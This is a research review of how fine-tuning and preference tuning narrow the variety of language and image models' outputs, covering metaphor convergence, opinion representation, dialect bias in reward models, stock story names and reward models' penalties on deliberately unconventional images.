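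Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tried to change a model's favourite metaphors directly. They fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about a thousand examples, including 30 that showed it how to write metaphors on unrelated subjects. The model then clearly favoured certain metaphors for subjects it hadn't been shown, such as calling time a river. Adding a single training example that used the favourite metaphor made it much more common, raising it to between 48% and 92% of answers across five subjects. When the added metaphor was outlandish ("Time is a sandwich made in the morning"), the model kept calling time a river. It took five to seven copies of an outlandish metaphor for the model to start using it.

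The researchers could also make base models converge without further training. Given only a request to complete a metaphor about time, Llama's base model produced comparisons ranging from a rubber band to a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same request, 87% of Llama's answers described time as a river, and 85% of those from Olmo 3's base model described it as a thief. Base models have evidently learned how a helpful assistant writes, including its conventional metaphors.

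*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) describes the same sequence for tasks such as picking random numbers. A base model can produce many patterns of answers, depending on the prompt. Fine-tuning narrows these to one, and reinforcement learning mostly shifts probability among the same few options.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that the sameness starts in the base model and that later training reveals and amplifies it. They seem right about where the favourites come from, but the amplification still matters because people use the models that have had the later training. A base model that usually ranks rivers first but still writes about worms is more varied than a later-trained model that nearly always writes about rivers.

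### Can approval be passed on through imitation?

The examples used in supervised fine-tuning often come from chatbots that have usually been through preference tuning already. Suppose raters train GPT-4 to prefer the story in which the daughter relights the lighthouse. GPT-4 then writes thousands of example stories, and a developer fine-tunes a new model on them. The new model would inherit the raters' preference before any preference tuning of its own. Anyone comparing variety before and after each stage would attribute the loss to supervised fine-tuning, although it began with GPT-4's preference tuning.

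This inference fits the Olmo 3 data, since GPT models wrote many of the Instruct examples, but none of these studies tests it directly.

In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on the same questions with three sets of answers: some by people, some by one Llama model and some by several different models. They then measured how predictable the resulting models' output was to the original Llama, on a scale where 1 means every word was fully predictable. The small model's output scored 1.30 before fine-tuning, 1.26 after training on one model's answers, 1.38 after training on several models' answers, and 2.68 after training on people's answers. Only training on people's answers made the output much less predictable.

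Even this doesn't isolate the effect of optimising for approval, because the teacher models and the Llama models that learned from them had all been through fine-tuning as well as whatever preference tuning their developers used. A clean test would fine-tune two copies of one base model, one on answers a teacher gave before its preference tuning and the other on answers it gave afterwards.

Other evidence suggests that training a model to imitate examples can narrow it even without raters. Jang and colleagues compared base and finished versions of Mistral 7B, whose makers describe it as fine-tuned without RLHF. Its error in matching stated proportions rose from 0.20 to 0.45, a bigger increase than in Llama 3.1 8B, which had RLHF. Mistral's examples may have come from tuned models, so this isn't decisive. But Skobelev and colleagues saw a similar narrowing when they trained a small Qwen model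 only on people's answers to opinion surveys. At first the model's answers became more concentrated, until two of them matched 2.2 times as often as two people's did. It approached human variety only with more examples, roughly 3,000.

Parikh asked Olmo 3.1 32B to pick a word about 200 times at each stage of training. The base model never chose "serendipity", but after fine-tuning it was the most common choice, at 14%. Preference tuning then cut its share to 7%, and reinforcement learning cut it to 2%. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, but some of those feature an imaginary tool that returns random words, and "serendipity" was the word it returned most often. Parikh warns that this link is a correlation. If those examples are the source, the model picked up the habit from text that another model wrote, without any rater having asked for it.

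So some of the variety lost at the imitation stage is probably an indirect effect of optimising for approval, and some is probably lost whenever a model learns from a limited set of examples. Nobody knows how much each contributes.

### How alike are different companies' models?

If companies train their models on one another's outputs, the models should share habits, and the census suggests that they do. Even among answers to "Name a condiment" that weren't "ketchup", 91% were "mustard".

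For longer answers, the evidence is more disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* treated two answers as convergent if their embedding similarity was above 0.8, and found that 61% of pairs converged, even with a sampling method designed to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues measured how often two answers with different ideas, such as one calling time a river and another calling it a thief, also scored above 0.8. The share was 20% when an AI model sorted the answers by idea and 32% when a clustering program did. Many different answers therefore count as the same under this threshold. But ordinary pairs scored above it two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so these false matches don't explain all of the convergence.

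The 50 most similar answers came from about eight of 25 models. We would expect about 22 models if they were interchangeable, and only one if each had a fully distinct style. Eight is closer to one, so the models are easier to tell apart than the "hivemind" label suggests.

In the best-known example, 25 models' metaphors for time formed two clusters, "river" and "weaver". But when Schaeffer and colleagues labelled a larger set of the original responses, 90% used a river and only 3% used weaving, with a long tail of other comparisons, so there was really one cluster. Time was, however, among the least varied of the twelve subjects they tried.

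*Artificial Hivemind* had no human answers to compare with, and neither did its critics. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from paid volunteers online, but gave up on using them because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions. For *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave standard creativity tests to both models and people. Parikh reports that the models' answers were far more similar to one another than the people's were. Together with the census, this is good evidence that models converge more than people do on short, open-ended tasks. It is still uncertain how much more they converge on a whole story or essay.

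### Models can also be too varied

Some models vary more than people do, which Skobelev and colleagues call over-dispersion. They measure it by dividing how often two answers from a model match by how often two people's answers match. A ratio below 1 means the model is too varied. If two answers from a model match 60% of the time and two people's answers match 30% of the time, the ratio is 2 and the model is too narrow.

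Researchers tested four small models on questions from three large opinion surveys, telling the model each time which demographic group to answer as. Three models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to human variety. The researchers then had the same models write computer programs and compared the structure of those programs with that of human solutions. The ratios for programs ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Gemma models were narrower than human programmers, and both Qwen models were more varied.

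Some of that extra variety may be error. The human programs had all passed the tests for their problem, while the models' programs only had to be readable as Python, and a program can be wrong in more ways than it can be right. But the census also found a milder case of extra variety with countries, where no answer was wrong. How narrow a model is therefore depends on the task and on which people it is compared with. Further training on enough human examples moved the models closer to human variety, whether they had started out less varied than people or more varied.

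### Are models becoming more alike?

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The models had to suggest original uses for ten everyday objects, such as a shoe or a hammer, and answer 100 open-ended requests of the kind users send. The researchers grouped the models by release date and measured the distance between answers from different companies' models.

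When models were asked for uses for objects, the average embedding distance between their answers fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On the ordinary requests it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check that companies with many models weren't driving the result, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per company in each period. The distance fell in every run. The downward trend is therefore solid for these prompts, though each model answered each prompt only once, and embedding distances also respond to length and layout, which have changed over the years.

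The census results are more mixed. Parikh scored each model, in bits, by how surprising its answers are given what all the other models say. Each extra bit means the other models are half as likely to give those answers. Across six major families, newer releases tended to score somewhat lower, meaning their answers were more conventional, but the link was weak and the comparison mixed small, fast models with flagships. When Parikh compared models only within each of these two groups, the overall trend was weak enough to be chance.

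That average combines families that moved in opposite directions. GPT models became more conventional, from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and so did Gemini, Grok and Qwen. Claude models also became more conventional at first, from 2.29 bits for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, the most conventional of all 105 models. Several models in the next generation were less conventional, with 1.67 for Opus 5, 1.76 for Fable 5 and 1.98 for Sonnet 5.5, though Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 scored only 1.35 and 1.30. Without Claude, the downward trend remains in the comparison by size, but Parikh decided to leave Claude out only after seeing the results.

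The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Patel and colleagues didn't separate small models from large ones, and they measured whole answers, so shared style counted as well as shared ideas. Most companies' models could have grown more alike since 2023 while at least one company's partly changed course, which would be consistent with both studies.

Some of the change may come from reasoning before answering, as many recent models do, rather than from training. Parikh was able to switch reasoning off in 25 models. Their average score was 1.54 bits with their usual settings and 2.10 without reasoning, so reasoning made them more conventional.

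Training can still push the same base model toward more or less variety. DeepSeek's V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories. V3.2, which was developed from the same base model with continued training and a new reinforcement learning recipe, did so in only 7. V3.2 was also the third most unusual model in the census, at 3.23 bits compared with 1.61 for V3-0324. Most of that gap came from V3.2 varying its answers more. When Parikh had both models give only their most likely answer, the gap shrank to about half a bit.

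## Are minority perspectives systematically removed?

Removal of minority perspectives is systematic only if the losses fall on identifiable groups, and on the same groups from one model to the next, whether or not anyone intends it. A model that outputs "oak" nearly every time someone asks for a tree reduces variety without leaving any group of people worse off, whereas dropping an opinion that most Nigerians hold would affect an identifiable group. Training that dropped a random view each time could reduce variety just as much without meeting this definition.

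It also matters whether a view has disappeared from the model altogether or only from its default answer, the one it gives when the user hasn't specified a point of view. A vegan who asks for a dinner recipe and gets one with chicken has lost very little if the model switches to lentils once she says she is vegan, but a lot if it keeps suggesting chicken. Researchers call this ability to switch on request "steerability".

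### Whose opinions come out by default

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared how nine language models and 60 demographic groups answered 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research's polls of Americans. The models, from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, are now obsolete but included base models and models tuned with human feedback.

The comparison produces a score from 0 to 1, based on how far a model's answers would have to move to match a group's. Suppose half of a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale and half answers "a fair amount". A model whose answer is always "a great deal" would have to move half its answers by one step out of three, so it scores 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83.

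Base models best matched Americans who were moderate, had lower incomes, and were Protestant or Catholic. OpenAI's tuned models were closer to liberal, well-educated and well-paid people. The table compares OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-003, the company's most recent tuned model in the study.

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
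| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The tuned model represented all four groups less well. Very liberal people lost about half as much representation as very conservative people, and high earners lost nearly two-thirds as much as low earners. So at least half of the loss came from a general narrowing of opinion, and the rest from bias against particular groups. The tuned model typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which is too high even for Democrats. On contentious topics, its answers converged on the most common views among liberals and moderates, so liberals' less common opinions disappeared too.

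The tilt was weaker in other models. AI21's tuned model matched the two political extremes about equally (0.778 and 0.782), and OpenAI's smallest tuned model matched very conservative people slightly better than very liberal ones. Even the models that leaned left overall gave answers closer to those of conservatives on religion.

The shift favoured well-paid liberal graduates, who are a minority of Americans, and text-davinci-003 matched the public as a whole less well than davinci did. The favoured groups resemble the raters OpenAI had described for an earlier model, who were mostly young, white or Southeast Asian, and college-educated. Santurkar and colleagues warn that OpenAI hasn't disclosed who rated its production models. But if the resemblance is more than a coincidence, these models won the approval of a small, unrepresentative group rather than of the public.

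Some groups' views were poorly reflected in every model, including those of people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers. OpenAI had almost no raters over 65, but base models, which are trained without raters, also matched older people's views poorly. The likelier cause is that these groups write less of the text on the internet.

### Can a tuned model still take the other side?

Santurkar and colleagues also told the models to answer as members of 22 groups. Most models improved a little for every group, so the gaps between groups remained. But this result doesn't show whether tuning made the models hard to steer. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested that in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* by doing the tuning themselves.

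They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each answer represented one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model towards each side and tested the copies on questions they hadn't seen. A model counted as steerable on a question only if it gave each side's answer when told to. They also checked whether it could recognise which answer belonged to which side.

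A second test used political questions from Pew on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans have opposing majorities. The table gives the results of supervised fine-tuning, averaged over both directions of training. The figures for everyday dilemmas come from Llama 3.1. The last column gives the results after the researchers then trained the models only to recognise which answer belonged to which side.

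| Share of unseen questions on which the model... | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday dilemmas: gives the favoured answer by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Everyday dilemmas: takes either side when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Everyday dilemmas: recognises both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Political questions: gives the favoured answer by default | 50% | 93% | 90% |
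| Political questions: takes either side when told to | 46% | 31% | 66% |
| Political questions: recognises both sides' answers | 13% | 33% | 64% |

After one-sided training on the dilemmas, the model gave the same answer whichever side it was told to take. This held even for questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of the training. Yet a short course of recognition training restored the model's ability to take either side when told to, while leaving its default answers mostly unchanged, so the other side's view must have been fairly easy to recover.

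Dierking and colleagues suspect that steering fails largely because the model can no longer identify the other side's answers. The political results fit this explanation less well, because one-sided training made the model better at identifying each side's answers but harder to steer. The loss of steerability was also smaller in the political results, partly because the model was already hard to steer. Before this training, it gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of the questions.

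The near-total loss on the dilemmas also depends on the multiple-choice format. When the model could answer in its own words, an AI judge rated how well it followed instructions on a scale of 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. The fine-tuned Llama's rating for the disfavoured side fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so it still argued for that side, though less fully, and its rating for the favoured side was 6.59. People usually talk to chatbots in sentences, so these ratings are probably closer to what a user would notice.

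All these figures come from fine-tuning, but preference tuning had similar effects. When the researchers applied DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, the favoured answer became nearly universal at every β they tried. Steerability depended much more on β, staying above 80% when β was 2 but falling below 25% when β was 0.05, which is within the range developers typically use.

In the RLHF runs, Dierking and colleagues simulated disagreement among raters by reversing the preferred answer on some of the training questions. With β at 0.001, Llama gave the favoured answer 92% of the time when the raters were unanimous and 93% when a quarter of the preferences were reversed. The minority had almost no effect because the reward model had learned a general rule from the majority and applied it to nearly every question. When 45% of the preferences were reversed, Llama still gave the favoured answer 70% of the time.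 These percentages are less reliable than those for fine-tuning, because after RLHF the models often put most of their probability on something other than the two answer letters.

RLHF also made the models harder to steer in free text than fine-tuning did. Averaged over both sides, the judge's rating fell from 6.28 to 5.85 after fine-tuning and to between 4.3 and 5.5 after RLHF. But some of the runs with the weakest push towards the favoured side had the largest drops, which looks more like general damage to the model than the removal of a viewpoint.

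The training could make a model collectivist or individualist, and conservative or liberal, so the method itself does not single out minorities. It removes whatever views the examples or the raters disfavour. The losses become systematic only if the people and models that supply the training data consistently lean the same way.

### Who does the rating

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, compare collecting preferences to holding an election. Voting theory usually assumes that every voter ranks every candidate, but in RLHF the raters may not represent the public, and each sees only a small selection of answers. If one rater in fifty is a devout Muslim, she may never see the pairs of answers where her faith would affect her choice.

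Most preference datasets also don't record enough about the raters to show which kinds of people were outvoted. In the earlier example, three in ten raters preferred the lighthouse logbook. Those three might have differed from the rest only in individual taste, or they might have been the only ones who had worked at sea, in which case training the reward model on the majority's choice overrides the preference of a group.

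*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected feedback from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in many countries, including samples that match the British and American censuses. Participants talked to models about subjects on which people and cultures disagree. Each rating is linked to a detailed profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can check whether a disagreement follows nationality or age, or is only individual taste. The sample still leaves out people who don't speak English and people who don't do online piecework.

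Models also come to give much less varied answers to questions like PRISM's. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3 lost 78% of its variety on PRISM's questions, more than its average loss across tasks. But we can't tell from that figure whose answers were lost.

### Dialects and countries

A reward model's score depends on how a text is written as well as what it says. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 requests, each with a better and a worse reply, and used software to convert them from mainstream American English into the dialect. Every model was less accurate at picking the better reply after the conversion, by an average of four percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

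Some of the mistakes were serious. One reward model correctly preferred a reply that refused when a request for a partner's iPhone PIN was in mainstream English, but preferred a reply that gave a PIN when the request was in African American English ("What my partner iPhone PIN?"). All 17 reward models also scored mainstream replies higher than replies in the dialect, even when the user had written in the dialect.

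The software may explain part of this. It applies fixed rules of grammar and spelling, and speakers of the dialect who reviewed the spelling rules rated the results only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The reward models may have given the text lower scores because it was awkward. Mire and colleagues also tested 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets and their translations into mainstream English. Six reward models scored the mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored the African American English significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. But tweets are unlike the chatbot replies that reward models normally score, so neither test is conclusive.

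It isn't obvious that a model should reply in the user's dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Replying in standard English is much easier to defend than picking the wrong answer because of the user's dialect.

A biased reward model doesn't always produce a biased chatbot, either. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) reports that one reward model rated 99.4% of other countries more negatively than the United States, but the chatbot tuned with it did not seem to have picked up this preference. So Mire and colleagues' results are a reason to check finished models for dialect bias, but they don't establish that tuning causes it.

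Ryan and colleagues found a dialect gap in finished models and measured when it appeared. They used transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word and the other guesses it. The players were American, Indian or Nigerian, and the model had to work out the word from their conversation. Base models were similarly bad with all three groups, getting about 5–8% of the words right. After supervised fine-tuning, one Mistral model improved by 29 percentage points on American conversations, 20 on Nigerian and 15 on Indian. Across the models they tested, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.

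The model therefore improved for Indian and Nigerian speakers, but it worked less well for them than for Americans. Preference tuning changed much less. In one model it significantly improved results for American English, and in another its effects were too small to distinguish from chance.

Performance in other languages depended on what happened to be in the fine-tuning data. Tülu 2's developers meant to train an English assistant, but about 13% of their examples were in other languages, and the model got better at answering questions in most of the languages tested. Only 71 of some 1.3 million examples were in Bengali, and the model got worse in that language, as did the three other chat models in the study.

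Opinions showed the clearest shift in a consistent direction. On 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered, every training recipe brought models closer to American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria. There was no such shift relative to Brazil, Germany or Australia. Ryan and colleagues attribute this to alignment, which in their paper includes fine-tuning as well as preference tuning.

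### Indian writers and American suggestions

A model's default matters most when people can't change it. Autocomplete built into an email program or a browser usually gives them no way to explain who they are or how they want to sound. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about their favourite food, their favourite celebrity, and a festival and how they celebrate it. They also wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly chose some of them to get GPT-4o suggestions as they typed, which they could accept with a single key.

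AI suggestions helped both Indian and American participants write more efficiently, but they helped the Americans more. They also made the Indians' writing more like the Americans', in both subject and style. For example, the Indians' preferences shifted towards Western foods, and they described their own food and festivals more as a Western visitor might, with less cultural detail.

Participants were paid to write short pieces of at least 50 words, and people may accept suggestions more readily in a task like that than in a letter to a friend. The experiment still comes closer to showing a cultural effect than any test of a model on its own, because it found a change in what people wrote. That change went in one direction, towards the group whose habits the model already matched.

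The study doesn't show that preference tuning caused the suggestions to favour American foods and phrasing. No participants received suggestions from a base model, which might have been just as skewed because so much of the text on the internet is American.

### Speaking for a group

Telling a model whose perspective to take may lead it to give every member of the group the same opinion. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) looked for this sameness by having models play crowds of individuals. They compared five pairs of small models. In each pair, one model had been through preference tuning and the other had not, or had been through one fewer round.

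In one task, the models named the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "fame". A person asked twice may give two different colours, but the answers of two different people usually differ more. The researchers measured that extra difference, which is a sign that a group contains distinct individuals. Real people scored 15.8. The models each played 150 people, in some runs with invented races, hometowns and jobs, and all the models scored well below that. Preference tuning lowered the score by about another 0.5.

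The second task asked questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, and similar questions about American politicians. The researchers used the answers to estimate the probability that a crowd held more than one idea of the same thing. For real people, this was 43% for animals and 69% for politicians. For most models it was far lower, and preference tuning lowered it by about another eight percentage points. One pair of models, built on Google's Gemma, was a partial exception in both tasks.

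Preference tuning made the simulated crowds more uniform, but most of the gap in variety between them and real people existed before tuning. Giving each simulated person an invented biography varied the answers less than adding unrelated or scrambled sentences to the prompt, so the biographies did little to reproduce the differences between real people. Occasionally the models varied more than the human participants. For the word "skin", the participants mostly chose light tones, while some models gave a wider range.

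Murthy and colleagues measured differences between individuals and didn't test whether particular groups lose more. They cite earlier work by Wang and colleagues, which found that models misportray marginalised groups and flatten the differences within them, and that changing the prompt or adding randomness doesn't prevent this.

Even a perfectly steerable model could remove minority perspectives. The political test by Dierking and colleagues used questions on which more than 65% of each group took that group's side. A model that follows instructions perfectly would give the majority's answer every time, and up to a third of very conservative Republicans would disagree with the "conservative" answer. The smaller the group, the less likely an outsider using the model is to notice the missing views.

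### How much of this comes from preference tuning

Much of the imbalance exists before any tuning. Base models already matched the views of older and widowed Americans poorly. Models also learn from books, so they inherit publishing's racial imbalance. Preference tuning amplifies majority views, so it strengthens these leanings when most raters share them.

Some of what tuning removes is hostile to minorities. Agarwal and colleagues cite studies in which language models portrayed Muslims as terrorists and repeated negative stereotypes about disabled people. Removing such text would lower a measure of variety, though few of the people it describes would want it kept. But tuning may not remove the underlying prejudice. Mire and colleagues cite research by Hofmann and colleagues suggesting that it can hide racial bias on the surface while the bias persists covertly.

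Some losses do fall on particular groups. Of these, the dialect gap came mostly from supervised fine-tuning, and nobody has traced the Indian writers' shift to any training stage. The evidence against preference tuning is strongest for opinions. OpenAI's older tuned models moved towards the views of people who resembled its known raters, and controlled experiments show that preference tuning can cause such a shift. But OpenAI's models had also had other training, and the experiments focused much more narrowly on pushing models in one direction than a commercial developer would.

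"Removed" is also too strong for most of these cases, because even heavily trained models could usually argue for the disfavoured side when someone asked them to in ordinary prose. But the burden of asking falls on people whose views the models don't give by default. An American liberal may get an answer that suits her without saying anything about herself, while a Nigerian user may have to say where he is from, and may then get a caricature.

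## Is unusual work filtered out?

Raters can also pass over a story because it is strange. The lighthouse logbook doesn't express any group's opinions, but it takes more effort to read than the daughter's rescue, and a busy rater may not have the patience for it.

A judge filters out unusual work only if it marks a story down for being strange, difficult or dark when the story is as good as its conventional rival. A strange story's defeat doesn't prove this bias, since many strange stories are bad. The bias is hard to test for because someone has to decide that the two stories are equally good.

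### Answers that divide raters

Preference datasets typically have only a few ratings per answer, so they can't distinguish an answer that everyone finds mediocre from one that some people love and others hate. *Artificial Hivemind* took 15 answers to each of 50 open-ended requests and had 25 people rate every answer from 1 to 5. It also collected 25 opinions on each of 500 pairs of answers.

The researchers then scored the same answers with six leading reward models and four AI judges, and checked how closely the scores followed the average human rating. The match was much weaker among answers that people rated about equally good and among answers that divided the raters.

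This matters because training magnifies small gaps in score, even a mistaken gap between two answers that people like equally.

However, some of the weaker match would appear even with a perfect judge. When answers have nearly the same average rating, most of the differences between those averages are due to chance, which no judge can predict. Averages are also less reliable when people disagree. The average of 25 ratings is typically off by about 0.1 if they split evenly between 3 and 4, but by about 0.4 if they split evenly between 1 and 5.

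Reward models are poor at judging divisive work, but this experiment doesn't show that they score it too low. The researchers didn't sort the answers by how unusual they were, and a reward model could overrate odd answers as often as it underrates them.

### Easy prose and trained readers

Even a reward model that predicted its raters' preferences perfectly would reproduce any dislike they had of difficult writing. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported in 2024 that non-expert readers preferred AI-written poems to human ones. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon had 28 trained writers, nearly all from American creative-writing programmes, and three chatbots of the time imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without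 knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

When judging writing quality, the trained writers chose the chatbot's passage about a quarter of the time, while general readers chose it about 57% of the time. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) looked at the reasons readers gave. Their study appears to use the same trained writers' judgments, with a smaller group of 131 general readers, so it doesn't independently confirm the result.

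Lay readers rewarded prose that flowed and was easy to follow. One objected to the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist famous for very long sentences. Experts wrote more about narrative voice and imagery, pointed to particular lines and penalised over-explaining. But in a later interview, one expert worried about having chosen "the easier as opposed to the more unique".

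The general readers barely agreed with one another. Their agreement on writing quality was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A reward model fitted to all these readers would average out their individual differences in taste and keep any leaning they share, so their disagreement would not necessarily protect variety. If raters favoured easy prose over difficult prose by 57 to 43, full training at a β of 0.1 would produce easy prose 94% of the time.

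The researchers in the first study also fine-tuned GPT-4o, one of the three chatbots, on the complete works of 30 of the authors. The trained writers then chose the AI passage 58% of the time, and general readers chose it 70% of the time, a wider margin than before. The fine-tuned models imitated distinctive styles more closely and used fewer clichés, so people who like smooth prose don't necessarily want stock phrases, and a chatbot could probably please them with less ordinary writing. Every passage imitated an established author, though, so nobody had to judge an unfamiliar kind of writing, as a rater would with the logbook.

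### Elias in the lighthouse

When asked for a story, chatbots often write about a lighthouse, and its keeper is often named Elias. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 5,000 stories from each of four small current models, using requests as simple as "Write a story." A lighthouse appeared in 51% of the stories and the name Elias in 27%. About 88% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Mara", "Elara", "clockmaker" and "librarian". Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

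To find the source, Hamilton and Mimno searched the training data of Olmo 3, the only one of the four with public data.

| Text | "Elias" per million words | "Lighthouse" per million words |
|---|---|---|
| Contemporary published novels | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Fiction in the base model's training text | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Fiction in the post-training data | 52.7 | 10.1 |
| Stories by the four models | 2,428 | 3,005 |

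Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data contained any of the 11 words. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, describe this as tracing the pattern to its source documents. Hamilton and Mimno are rightly more cautious, concluding that the words' frequency in the training data can't explain their frequency in the models' stories. The post-training examples do use "Elias" about 20 times as often as novels do, so a model could have picked up the name there without any rater asking for it. But the models used it about 46 times as often as the examples did, and something else must account for that increase.

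Approval is an obvious possible cause. One of the 11 words appeared in 3% of stories in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8% in the DPO data and 11% in the reinforcement learning data. But Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred story in each DPO pair. If lighthouses were just as common in the rejected stories, the pairs would not have trained the model to favour them. Comparing the preferred and rejected stories would be a simple next step.

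The result is more puzzling because the rest of the training data includes fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, as well as crude humour and adult content. Olmo 3 was trained on plenty of unusual stories, yet it still writes about lighthouses. Hamilton and Mimno suggest this may be because developers train models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult material, which may leave the safest stories as the default. They haven't tested this. If they are right, companies' caution filtered out unusual work, rather than readers' taste.

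Names show the same narrowness in other languages. Mozo Quesada and colleagues gathered 44,782 stories from 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. Some of the prompts included instructions meant to vary the names. Without such instructions, a model typically gave more than a fifth of its characters the same name. In the French stories, 16.6% of characters were named Leo, compared with 0.7% of births in the French register.

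When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned each model's 20 favourite names, the chance that two characters shared a name fell from about 7% to under 2%. That is a large improvement, although the researchers say that the new names concentrate just as heavily as the old ones. New favourites did appear, such as "Hemlock", which Google's Gemma used 44 times. The models also invented more names, so the share of characters in German stories with a name from a real register fell from 43% to 9%. A vaguer instruction to avoid clichéd names didn't help.

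Readers don't seem to strongly prefer the stock names. Three people, one of them the study's first author, compared 12 pairs of stories. One story in each pair had the model's usual names, and the other had names that software had selected to avoid repeats. By majority vote, the selected names seemed more natural in six pairs and the usual ones in two, with four ties. Twelve pairs are too few to settle the matter, but they don't support the idea that models use stock names such as Elias because readers prefer them.

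### Pictures that are meant to be ugly

Images allow a cleaner test because a user can ask for blur or gloom, which makes a picture that has it the better answer. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, had an AI model add features that people usually mark down, such as poor lighting or clashing colours, to 300 ordinary captions. They generated one picture from each original caption and one from its altered version, then checked which picture each reward model scored higher for the altered caption. They used another AI model, whose judgements agreed closely with people's, to determine which picture fitted that caption better.

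A second test used pictures of happy people and copies edited to make them look angry, afraid or sad. The edits were meant to leave everything else unchanged. A reward model passed if it gave the higher score to the picture whose emotion matched the caption. The table includes two older models, BLIP and CLIP, which only measure how well a picture matches a text and weren't trained on people's preferences.

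| Model | Trained on preferences? | Chose the picture that fitted the altered caption | Chose the angry face when the caption asked for anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | No | 97% | 96% |
| CLIP | No | 91% | not reported |
| PickScore | Yes | 85% | not reported |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76% | 55% |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38% | 19% |

BLIP and CLIP could identify the picture that fitted, so the task wasn't too hard for a small model. Several of the reward models are built on BLIP or CLIP, and most of these did worse than the models they started from, which suggests that preference training caused the decline. Accuracy varied widely among the reward models, though. PickScore was usually right, while HPSv3 did worse than chance.

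HPSv3's training data may explain why. Its developers accepted only raters who agreed with professional artists at least 80% of the time, so expert taste doesn't automatically protect unusual pictures. They also trained only on pairs where they had more than 95% confidence in the raters' agreement. Guo and colleagues point out that this discards the disagreements that would reveal a taste for unconventional pictures. Without those disagreements in the training data, the minority who have that taste can't even narrow the gap between two pictures' scores.

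HPSv3 also gives low scores to admired art. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* gets 5.23, while polished AI images often get between 10 and 15. About 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86, which would put them tenth of 12 on HPSv3's ranking of image generators. Guo and colleagues took 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain or extreme exposure and, for each one, had an AI model generate a clean picture of the same subject. Even when the caption specified the photograph's style, HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average.

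The faces are better evidence than the photographs and paintings, because a single AI model produced all the faces and little changed except the expression. The photographs came from cameras and the clean pictures from an AI generator, so HPSv3 may have been rewarding the gloss typical of AI images as well as penalising blur.

Some of these preferences concern people's looks. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that attractive faces distort reward models' scores. It also cites research showing that an older, widely used aesthetic scorer rated pictures of women higher than those of men and of LGBTQ+ people.

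Guo and colleagues also tested image generators, including DanceFlux, a version of the image model Flux Dev trained further on an aesthetic score. When captions asked for angry faces, DanceFlux's pictures scored 0.27 out of 1 for anger, compared with 0.51 for Flux Dev's. For happy faces, DanceFlux scored higher, at 0.61 against 0.50. When a caption asked for an unattractive picture, 64% of DanceFlux's attempts fitted the caption no better than its ordinary pictures did.

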